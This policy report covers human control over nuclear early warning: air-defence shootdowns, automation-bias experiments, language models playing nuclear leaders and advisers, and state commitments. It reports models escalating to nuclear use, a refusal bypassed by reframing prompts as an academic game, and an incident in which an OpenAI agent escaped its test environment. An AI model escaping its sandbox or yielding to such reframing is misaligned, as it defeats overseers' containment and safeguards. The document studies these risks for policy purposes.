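Bode and Watts argue that these accidents are part of a longer trend. They examined 28 air-defence systems and found that operators had moved from actively controlling the weapons to passively supervising them as designers automated more tasks. This left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They have little to do for most of a shift, but in an emergency they must quickly recognise that the software is wrong and work out what is happening. In automatic mode, several short-range systems reportedly take only about six seconds to engage a target after detecting it.

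Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful human control: operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to examine the machine's reasoning instead of simply trusting it. They must also be able to stop an attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but their training had not covered the system's known faults, and they had a poor picture of the airspace and about a minute to decide, so their control was largely nominal. Laboratory experiments can measure excessive trust in machines more directly than accident reports can.

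Bode and Watts also discuss two later airliner shootdowns. In 2014 a Buk missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launcher was apparently operating without the radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it. In January 2020 an Iranian crew on high alert shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176. The role of automation is much less clear in these cases, because outsiders don't know which mode either crew was using. Bode and Watts support a treaty on autonomous weapons and chose to study accidents, so their work is better evidence of how control can fail than of how often it does.

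### What time and a second source would have changed

| | Hawaii | Vincennes | Patriot and the Tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's data | No missile data involved | Correct altitude | Wrong classification |
| Human error | Took a drill for an attack | Reported a climb as a descent | Accepted the classification |
| Time to decide | About a minute | Less than five minutes | About a minute |
| Source that could have exposed the error | Colleagues or Pacific Command | The officers' own consoles or the Sides | Headquarters' picture of the airspace |

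The Tornado is the clearest case in which giving the crew more time and another source of information would probably have prevented the deaths. Even waiting without doing anything else would have helped, because the software would probably have corrected itself. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had really been a missile aimed at their radar. More time and another source might also have saved the F/A-18, although less is publicly known about the choices of the crew that fired on it.

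A translator in Hawaii would have needed only a short phone call. On the Vincennes, a translator would also have had to be away from the gunfight and look at the measurements directly, because a second person who only heard the shouted reports would probably have believed them too. For nuclear warning, this suggests that a translator should report measurements separately from interpretations. Rogers would have learned much more from "Twelve thousand feet and rising, identity uncertain" than from "F-14".

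Some of these failures happened because people were part of the process. An automatic link would not have misheard the word "exercise", although it could have passed on a fault like the one in NORAD's chip. On the Vincennes, the Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The report gained authority as it was passed on, because the adviser trusted the operator and the captain trusted the adviser. This fits Sagan's idea of social shirking. Adding a translator could lengthen such a chain.

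People also need a prepared way to take back a mistake. In Hawaii, the officer who sent the alert did not respond while colleagues tried to cancel it, and they had to work out how to correct it. A translator who mistakenly reported an attack might freeze in the same way. Another officer should be able to retract the report immediately, using a message that both sides have practised.

### From air defence to strategic warning

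Air-defence crews and nuclear warning officers both look for rare attacks among many harmless events, and both must decide with incomplete information. Both can easily misread silence. The Vincennes crew treated an unanswered radio call as a sign of hostility, and the Patriot software treated the lack of a transponder signal the same way. A warning officer could make a similar mistake if a satellite stopped transmitting during a crisis.

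The differences between air-defence crews and a warning officer mostly favour the warning officer. Air-defence crews may die if they hold fire against a real attack, and the crew that judges the threat often also fires. A nuclear translator would only report a judgement, and would have about five minutes in the illustrative time budget, while the Patriot crew had one minute. The United States also has separate satellites and radars for checking a missile warning, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was nearly cut off from other sources of information. So these accidents don't show that a well-placed translator would fail as often as an air-defence crew.

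Nuclear warning is harder in one respect, though, because air-defence crews regularly see real aircraft and nobody has seen a nuclear missile attack. The NORAD officers who dismissed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 were working in peacetime, so the Vincennes case is probably a better guide to how officers might interpret a warning while their country is fighting. It also supports Hart and Goldwater's view that the people who decide whether an attack is under way should not be the ones who have to respond to it.

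## Experiments on people and language models

Researchers can measure how often people trust a faulty machine by choosing when it is wrong and counting the people who notice. Many of these experiments study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt, as the Patriot crew did when software labelled a British Tornado as a missile. A warning officer would risk this error by reporting an attack solely because the software indicated one. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no prompt comes, even though other evidence shows that something is wrong. For example, the officer might ignore strange heat readings because the software raised no alarm.

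The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in a 1999 study. Students did a simple simulated flight task with instruments that were always right. Some also had an automated aid that monitored the instruments and was usually right. The students with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and some followed its wrong advice even when the instruments contradicted it.

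We can't infer the error rate of trained warning officers from students in a simple simulator. But these students had a second, more reliable source of information, as a translator is supposed to have, and it didn't always help. Giving a translator a telephone line to the radar station may therefore not be enough unless the procedure requires the call.

A firebreak does less to prevent errors of omission, because the translator only starts work when a warning arrives. If software discards the heat readings from a real launch, the translator has nothing to interpret. To catch this, somebody would have to check the sensor data routinely, even when the software raised no alarm.

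### Who trusts an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including Britain, China, Russia and the United States. Respondents identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice. The researchers varied whether the advice came from a person or an AI, and how competent they made the adviser sound.

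People who knew least about AI were slightly too reluctant to use its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the over-reliance to beginners knowing enough to feel they understand AI, but not enough to recognise where it fails. The difficulty of the task and people's general trust in AI also affected how much they relied on it.

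If the same pattern holds for warning officers, a short introductory course on AI could make a translator worse at the job. However, the experiment compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, rather than assigning some of them to learn about it. Those people may have differed in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't establish that training would change an officer's performance in this way.

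Horowitz and Kahn defend surveying the general public by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do this task differently from other people. This argument is less convincing for missile warning, where officers have specialised training and work as a team.

People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's advice when the evidence supports it. Earlier research that Horowitz and Kahn review found that people trust a normally reliable system less once it has failed, and that they become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. Other studies found that time pressure makes automation bias more likely. A missile warning combines very high stakes with very little time, so the stakes could make a translator more wary of a program while the time pressure makes automation bias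 more likely. A translator could trust a new program too much in its first week and too little after its first false alarm.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects whole armed forces to follow roughly this sequence. At first, people overestimate a new technology and stop looking for its errors. Later, they may underestimate it. Horowitz warns that automation bias could lead a future officer in Petrov's position to defer to the machine, but writes that there is only "nascent evidence, at best" about how militaries will bring AI into their nuclear systems. If the sequence is right, keeping a person between warning and launch authorisation matters most in the first few years after a new warning program enters service.

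### The president's 15 minutes

The president also has to judge a warning. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg built the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation of that experience. According to Princeton SGS, the university programme that hosted the work, they ran their studies from September to December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

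The participant puts on a virtual reality headset and sits behind the president's desk in the Oval Office. An alarm sounds and a voice announces a national emergency. D'Agostino (2022), in *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, describes being moved to a secure facility where a digital clock counts down from 15 minutes. Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, found three sheets of paper on the desk, each describing a different retaliatory strike. The most moderate would have killed at least five million people and the largest up to 45 million. Borger struggled to take in the details because people were shouting through the earpiece and from the screens.

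Participants could choose not to strike, but Kütt told Borger that very few made that choice, although their information was incomplete. We can't tell from this what the exact rate was, or how many of those who retaliated were sure that the attack was real. In a later seminar, Weiner and Kütt said that their results, from one experiment and two controlled observations, cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally when facing an incoming strike. They deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a public archive as Weiner and Kütt (2025), *Nuclear Biscuit*, due for release in December 2025.

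These results are not a reliable estimate of how often a president would retaliate. Participants knew that nobody would die, and someone who has put on a headset to experience a nuclear crisis may want to see what happens next. The sheets of paper also listed three ways to attack but no option to wait. On the other hand, participants had more time than a real president might have, which Bruce Blair and the Congressional Research Service estimate could be less than ten minutes.

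The risk of an accidental launch depends heavily on how the president reacts to a false warning. The illustrative detector, with a false warning on one day in 1,000, led to an accidental launch about every 2,700 years, on the guess that presidents would launch on one false warning in 1,000. If they launched on half of them, the interval would fall to about five and a half years. The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 don't help to choose between these figures, because officers dismissed them before any president had to decide. They are evidence that the officers were good at catching false warnings. The Nuclear Biscuit gives a reason to fear that the president would be bad at it, which strengthens the case for stopping or correcting false warnings before they reach the president.

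Individual presidents may also differ a great deal. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) examined how people weigh nuclear strikes when considering different possible outcomes of a war, and how political identity, gender and a tendency to punish affect their preferences. It found no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war. A translator briefing a president can't rely on a standard reaction to the words "possible attack", so practising with one president may be poor preparation for briefing the next.

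### Automated threats and the motive to remove the person

A government might also want to remove the person between warning and launch. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would destroy the country that made it. Handing the decision to a computer could make the threat more believable, because no person could then back down. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared this kind of commitment to a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the window.

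Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested the idea on people in Britain. They surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. All read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but didn't mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a second version, in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear strike.

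That explicit threat came in two versions. In one, people kept control of the launch. In the other, AI would launch a nuclear weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order. The table compares the automated version with the human-controlled one.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
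|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1 per cent against 38.5) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower: 20 per cent strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9 per cent | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

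The first survey told people that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that phrase from the later surveys because a real system might have an override, which makes the second survey a fairer test. In that survey, automation made the threat more believable but did not significantly change what people wanted to do about it.

The MPs' answers are the most relevant, because MPs are closer to the people who would have to respond. Their answers are also the most puzzling, because they thought the automated threat no more likely to lead to a nuclear strike, yet fewer were willing to defy it. The difference was nine percentage points, or about ten MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for a computer, which can't be bargained with, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to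 justify to voters. The survey didn't test either explanation.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarise the findings more simply in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, writing that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first public survey clearly found both effects. In their longer account, they acknowledge that the result for MPs makes the incentive to automate "somewhat limited".

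Still, even a limited incentive is a problem for the firebreak. The automated threat in the survey depends on a direct link between early warning and launch, which Klare and Liang want to prohibit. A state that publicly separated the two systems would give up the threat, but keeping them connected would risk a nuclear launch whenever its radar mistook an airliner for a strike aircraft.

The survey also avoided the problem of verification by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on. In reality, outsiders would struggle to tell whether software or an officer controlled the last step, so a leader could claim to have automated the launch while secretly keeping a person in place, or do the reverse. The experiments measured how the target of a threat would react, but not whether any leader would accept the loss of control that making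 the threat requires.

### Language models as national leaders

A different concern is that leaders might use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for advice in a crisis, and that the advice might make nuclear war more likely. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

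On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and notified only that model.

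In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, an attack on the enemy's homeland. The rates for individual models were lower.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached a strategic threat | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
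|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the accident rule, which turned a lesser choice into total war. A translator between warning and authorisation would not have helped in those two cases, because the error arose after the decision. Catching it would have required someone to check the outgoing order against what the leader had chosen.

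No model chose one of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which happened in about 7 per cent of moves. When one side took a nuclear step, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is worrying because launch under attack also imposes a deadline, so a model that seemed restrained in tests without one might behave differently during a missile warning. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

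League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, reached a different result with a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. In the first version, the AI players set their own goals and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side was given an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

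League and Dawson suspect that the objective caused the escalation. Others blame the training data, which contains far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't rule out that explanation. The players in their study could also write their own moves, while Payne's had to choose from a list.

Some of the models' explanations in Payne's games suggest that instructions matter. In one game, Claude justified a strategic nuclear threat by citing its role as aggressor and an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. The training data may still have influenced how it interpreted that instruction. If a government took advice from a model, the person who wrote the prompt might affect the advice as much as the choice of model would, and a president hearing the advice would probably never see the prompt.

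Payne's games had no human players, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't show that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. The participants in the Nuclear Biscuit were also ready to use them. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people more directly in a 2024 study. According to Payne, they found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, though that game had no nuclear options.

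In Payne's simulation, a model's choice took effect without any person approving it, so the result is relevant to systems that act on machine advice automatically. Payne writes that nobody is proposing such an arrangement for nuclear decisions. The models received written descriptions of events, not sensor readings, so the games did not test whether AI can recognise a missile in satellite data. A command system could contain both a very accurate missile classifier and a model that gives reckless strategic advice.

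### Language models as advisers

A more likely role for a language model is to recommend an option that a person then considers. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in that role in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country being advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each model every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

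In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, and together with nuclear use they made up between 8 per cent (ERNIE 4.5) and 23 per cent (GLM-4.7) of a model's answers.

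The benchmark's figure of less than 2 per cent is a share of answers, while Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing on each turn, so a typical game contained about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 1.9 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the highest rate in the benchmark, about 45 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. The way of counting could therefore explain much of the gap. The rest may come from the games, in which opponents provoked each other and somebody had to win.

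The inconsistency of the advice may matter more to a translator than the average rates. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see a confident recommendation, with no sign that another run might contradict it.

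Asking a model the same question several times would be an easy way to expose inconsistent advice, but consistent answers wouldn't show that the advice was good. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The country being advised also made a large difference. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine and is not necessarily bias. The pressure sentences had a smaller effect, raising the rate by at most about eight percentage points.

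The language of a prompt can affect how often a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the role of strategic adviser to a country whose enemy had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The models saw the same nine rounds of history and had to choose a move for the tenth, so only the language varied. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a strike. Presenting the choice as a move in an academic game got all nine to take part, so the experiment measured their behaviour with one of their safeguards removed.

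These studies tested models that are no longer the strongest available. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) announced Scale AI's benchmark on 3 December 2026, but the models tested include older ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no published crisis game appears to name a model released in late 2026. Newer models may be more or less restrained, so these rates can't be applied to them. Jensen and colleagues warn that even the same model may behave differently once a military adds its own instructions, documents and tools.

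Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames run with language models should not guide planning, doctrine or crisis response without a safety case, which is a documented, auditable argument that the use is safe. Matlin thinks the right use of open-ended games today is to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions. By that standard, Payne's results are a good reason for a government to test an AI adviser under a deadline before using it in a crisis, but a poor basis for predicting what would happen in one.

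### An experiment on the translator

None of these studies tests the translator's job. The participants were students, members of the public, MPs and policy professionals, and none faced real consequences. The studies also don't compare an officer who copies a warning with one who approves it and one who translates it, the comparison the firebreak proposal most needs.

For such an experiment, researchers could recruit serving or retired warning officers and assign them at random to one of the three jobs. Each officer would see the same series of simulated warnings. Most would be false alarms, caused by things such as test data, a failed chip, a harmless rocket launch or a forged input. A few cases would represent real attacks, and the software would raise no alarm for some of these, to test for errors of omission.

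Half of the officers in each job would have a line to a sensor that didn't use the software. The other half would have a second screen fed by the same software. This would separate the value of translation from the value of independent evidence. The researchers would also vary the time limit, perhaps from one to five minutes.

Other participants would play the president. They would receive the officer's message, which could be the software's original figure or a statement in the officer's own words, then estimate the chance of an attack and choose a response. For half of them, the written options would include waiting for more information. This would test whether a list of only strikes pushes people towards retaliation, as it may have done in the Nuclear Biscuit.

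Researchers would mainly measure how many false warnings reached the president as attacks, how many real attacks the officers dismissed or understated, and how long the officers took. Suppose officers who approve would pass on 20 per cent of false warnings and officers who translate would pass on 10 per cent. Researchers would need about 200 independent judgements from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

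One officer's judgements are not fully independent of each other, because a careless officer will tend to be careless each time. If every officer judged 20 false warnings and the correlation between one officer's judgements were 0.1, each group would need nearly 600 judgements, or about 30 officers, so comparing three jobs would take about 90 officers. Testing the effect of the second source within each job would take more. Measuring missed attacks would also take more, because each officer would see only a few attacks.

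Twenty false warnings in a day or two would also be unrealistic, since American officers evaluated about two possible threats a week in 1979 and 1980. An officer who knows an experiment is under way will be looking for tricks. Spreading the warnings over several months of ordinary shifts would help, but only a government could arrange that, and it would probably classify the results.

Some outcomes would count against the proposal. If officers who translated did better than those who approved only when they had the independent sensor, a government should fund the sensor line first. If they stopped more false warnings but also dismissed many more real attacks, the case for the proposal would depend on whether the country could still retaliate after waiting. If the simulated presidents ordered strikes as often after a careful statement of doubt as after a bare missile count, translation would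 do little to improve the president's decision, although separating warning from launch authorisation could still keep a warning from triggering an automatic response.

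## What nuclear-armed states have promised and are building

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said publicly that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. None of the main texts requires a state to separate early warning from authorisation, and several don't mention early warning. The United States plans to connect its nuclear command system to the data networks of its conventional forces, and China is building the sensors it would need to launch on warning.

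### Informing, deciding and executing

France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) jointly made the broadest promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, undertaking to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This covers actions before a decision, such as assessing a missile warning, and actions after it, such as authenticating the president's order. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" itself.

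Suppose software sends the president a report of thirty missiles heading for North Dakota, and the president orders a launch before any officer has assessed the warning. This would break the 2022 promise if assessment counts as a critical action. It would be consistent with what Biden and Xi affirmed, because a person made the decision.

The table compares the main texts, most of which the Arms Control Association collected in July 2026.

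| Text | Key words | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Warning, decision and execution |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions" | Execution |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Weapons systems "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | Control of weapons |
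| Indian statement, 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| Pakistani statement to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Decision |
| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Warning and execution |
| Russian report to the same conference, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Unclear |

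Pakistan has also endorsed the broader wording, in the final document of a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI. France referred to the 2022 promise in its 2026 report to the treaty conference.

Even the broader wording allows a weak check, because an officer who copies the software's report onto another screen counts as a human involved in informing the decision. The word "critical" lets each government choose which actions are critical, and Su, Wan and colleagues found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that states had not yet said which ones they would keep under human control.

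The American wording has also changed slightly. In 2022 the Biden administration's nuclear posture review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 promises one "in all cases", without the reference to all critical actions. One officer anywhere between the satellite and the president would satisfy a literal reading of the newer text. The change may be an accident of drafting, and the Arms Control Association treats the report as reaffirming the earlier policy.

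China's white paper focuses on unauthorised actions. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, similarly describes the aim of a US-Chinese agreement on human control as securing the leaders' absolute control by preventing other people or machines from making unauthorised decisions. A launch that the leaders authorised on a false warning would not violate that principle.

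*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* also makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the checks on messages from command authorities or the need for human action in carrying out the president's decisions. The checks on messages guard against a forged launch order but not against a false warning. Congress expressed the view that AI could strengthen the security of early-warning networks. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, confirms in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning.

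In the same 2022 paper, the three governments said they would continue to have procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information" in a crisis. This promise doesn't mention AI, but it would help a translator more than any of the others. It is hard to reconcile with an option that leaves the American president less than ten minutes.

All of these are political statements, with no penalty for breaking them. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. Some have also avoided precise language. Kimball notes that the State Department's 2023 declaration on military AI originally included the promise about informing and executing, but the current version omits it. Russia opposes using "meaningful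 human control" in international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. The objection has some merit, but Russia's own term, "decisive role", is no clearer.

### New links in the American system

The Pentagon's plan for connecting its forces is called Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), or CJADC2 when it includes allies. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe its three functions as "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is central to the second, in which software sorts incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. The fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3.

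Data usually passes from a sensor through a series of people to a weapon. In 2021, a national commission on AI said it expected AI to automate some of those stages and eventually replace the series with a web of sensors and weapons. This saves time for conventional forces, but in nuclear warning it would remove the people who might notice that the data is false.

It is unclear how far the Pentagon has adopted AI in nuclear operations. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped analyse vast streams of data. Three months later, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations were a lower priority as the Pentagon adopted AI for planning, intelligence and office work. Both accounts can be true, since Strategic Command does a great deal of analysis that isn't missile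 warning. If Scharre and Depp are right, the Pentagon still has time to decide which connections to allow.

Some of the new links would bring warning and authorisation closer together, and others would not.

| Link | Does it bring warning and authorisation closer? |
|---|---|
| Warning data feeds software that proposes responses | Yes. A false warning could reach the president with a list of strikes attached |
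| Conventional planners and nuclear warning staff share one fused picture | Yes, if the picture also reaches the president's conference without an officer's own assessment |
| One AI security program protects both networks | Possibly, because the program would have access to both |
| Sensor tracks go directly to missile-defence interceptors | No, unless the same feed also reaches nuclear forces or planners |
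| Software chooses the safest route for a launch order | No, if it can only carry an order that a person has already given |
| Software predicts when equipment will fail | No |

Missile defence has the strongest case for a direct link between warning and launch, because an interceptor will miss if people have to deliberate before it is fired. The Trump administration announced a large expansion of missile defence, the Golden Dome, in January 2025. If the Pentagon's planned AI engine for fusing sensor data only directs interceptors, which carry no nuclear warheads, the link doesn't remove anybody from the nuclear decision. The danger is that others will start using such a fast and convenient feed. Keeping it separate from nuclear launch decisions would require a rule that nuclear planners and bomber bases can't subscribe to it.

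Interceptors could also cause a false warning in another country. A large interceptor launched from Alaska produces a heat plume that a foreign satellite might detect before anyone knows where the interceptor is going.

AI used for cybersecurity poses a less obvious problem. Scharre and Depp mention cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon is still bringing AI into NC3, and this is a sensible use. But a security program that can change settings on both the warning and authorisation networks could connect them by mistake, or let an intruder do so. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. It argues for layered barriers between AI tools and any data or functions they have no authority to use, though it doesn't conclude that such an agent could break into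 nuclear command systems. Its argument favours building a firebreak with separate wiring rather than a software rule, and with a separate security program on each side.

### Early warning in China, Russia and India

For decades, China had so little early warning that it would have struggled to launch on a false alarm, but that is changing. Su and colleagues describe a layered network of satellites, over-the-horizon radars and radars for detecting stealth aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles. Analysts believe joint theatre command posts collect and distribute the data. These posts also direct conventional operations, so staff following a conventional war may also be handling nuclear warnings.

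American officials cite China's new missile silos as evidence that it may be adopting launch on warning. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, wrote in 2020 that the country could react within minutes and retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed. One retired officer's article doesn't establish what China would do, but the capability he described makes a false warning dangerous.

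China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. According to Jiang, some Chinese experts believe this policy simplifies NC3 and relieves time pressure. They are right if China waits for a nuclear explosion before retaliating. If it launches on warning, the promise does not protect against a false alarm, because leaders who believed the alarm would think they were striking second.

Russia has few working early-warning satellites. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists receiving data on a ballistic missile launch among the conditions for considering nuclear use. It also lists harm to critically important state or military infrastructure, which might include the warning radars. Losing a radar could therefore make it harder for Russian officers to check a warning and also count as a reason for nuclear use. None of this shows whether a person has to interpret the data before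 it reaches the leadership, and the automatic features of the Perimeter system operate only later.

India divides its nuclear command in an unusual way. Only a political council can authorise nuclear use, and an executive council gives it information for the decision. On paper, this is close to organisational separation, although India doesn't say whether warning data can reach the political council by another route. India has also been negotiating to buy long-range warning radars from Russia, and it now keeps some missiles in sealed canisters that allow them to be stored with their warheads attached. The canisters shorten the time between an order and a launch, which leaves less time to withdraw an order based on a mistake, but they don't connect warning to authorisation.

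### Real attacks that look like the start of a nuclear war

When nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, a real but purely conventional attack can cause a new kind of false nuclear warning. CSIS explained that sharing gives an enemy a reason to attack warning sensors in a conventional war.

Ukraine's drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is only mildly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have been clearing the way for a nuclear strike of its own. Russia would find the same damage much harder to interpret if American drones had caused it.

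Sharing a radar changes what its loss means. For example, suppose that during a conventional war between nuclear powers, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack, and that an enemy about to launch one would have a 9 in 10 chance of first destroying a certain radar.

| Use of the radar | Chance that an enemy with no nuclear plan destroys it | Chance of a nuclear attack, given that it has been destroyed |
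|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warning only | 1 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Nuclear warning and conventional air defence | 30 per cent | 3 per cent |

Using the radar for other purposes as well as nuclear warning makes the alarming event thirty times as common in wars where the enemy has no nuclear plan, so each occurrence is much weaker evidence of such a plan. An officer who learned the job when the radar served only nuclear warning might still react as if the chance of a nuclear plan were 48 per cent.

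A translator is badly placed to deal with this because the usual checks only confirm that the attack happened. If a drone has hit the radar, nobody answers the phone, the satellites may have detected the explosion, and there was no exercise. The translator still has to judge the enemy's intentions, which no sensor can detect. The translator may also have lost the best source for checking the next warning. In the earlier crisis example, a clear radar screen reduced the chance of an attack from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, but without the radar it would stay at 50 per cent.

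Cyberattacks raise the same difficulty. American and Chinese experts have discussed espionage against NC3 networks, attacks on systems with both military and civilian uses, and third parties who might want to provoke a war. A translator who knows that an intruder is in the warning network may still not be able to tell spying from sabotage, because the access needed for each can look the same. Jamming is also a problem because it can stop after a few minutes and leave no wreckage to examine.

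An incoming missile's warhead can be ambiguous, as well as its target. In May 2025 India struck an air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres, with BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Radar can't show whether a warhead is nuclear, and the translator's illustrative procedure, at five minutes, would take too long. Su and colleagues think the experience gives Pakistan a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI. That would be dangerous, because faster software still couldn't identify the warhead. At these distances, the only workable firebreak is a decision not to respond with nuclear weapons until the missile has landed.

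The translator can still help in these cases. Telling the president "A drone has destroyed one radar, we are in a conventional war, and no sensor has detected a missile launch" is much better than reporting an "attack on nuclear warning system", but the president still has to decide how to respond. A promise not to attack warning systems would help more, and Jiang recommends that China and the United States explore a version of it for the AI systems within NC3. The two countries would first have to agree on which shared systems were off limits, and declaring a radar off limits might encourage its owner to use it for conventional operations too.

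### Why the military wants faster connections

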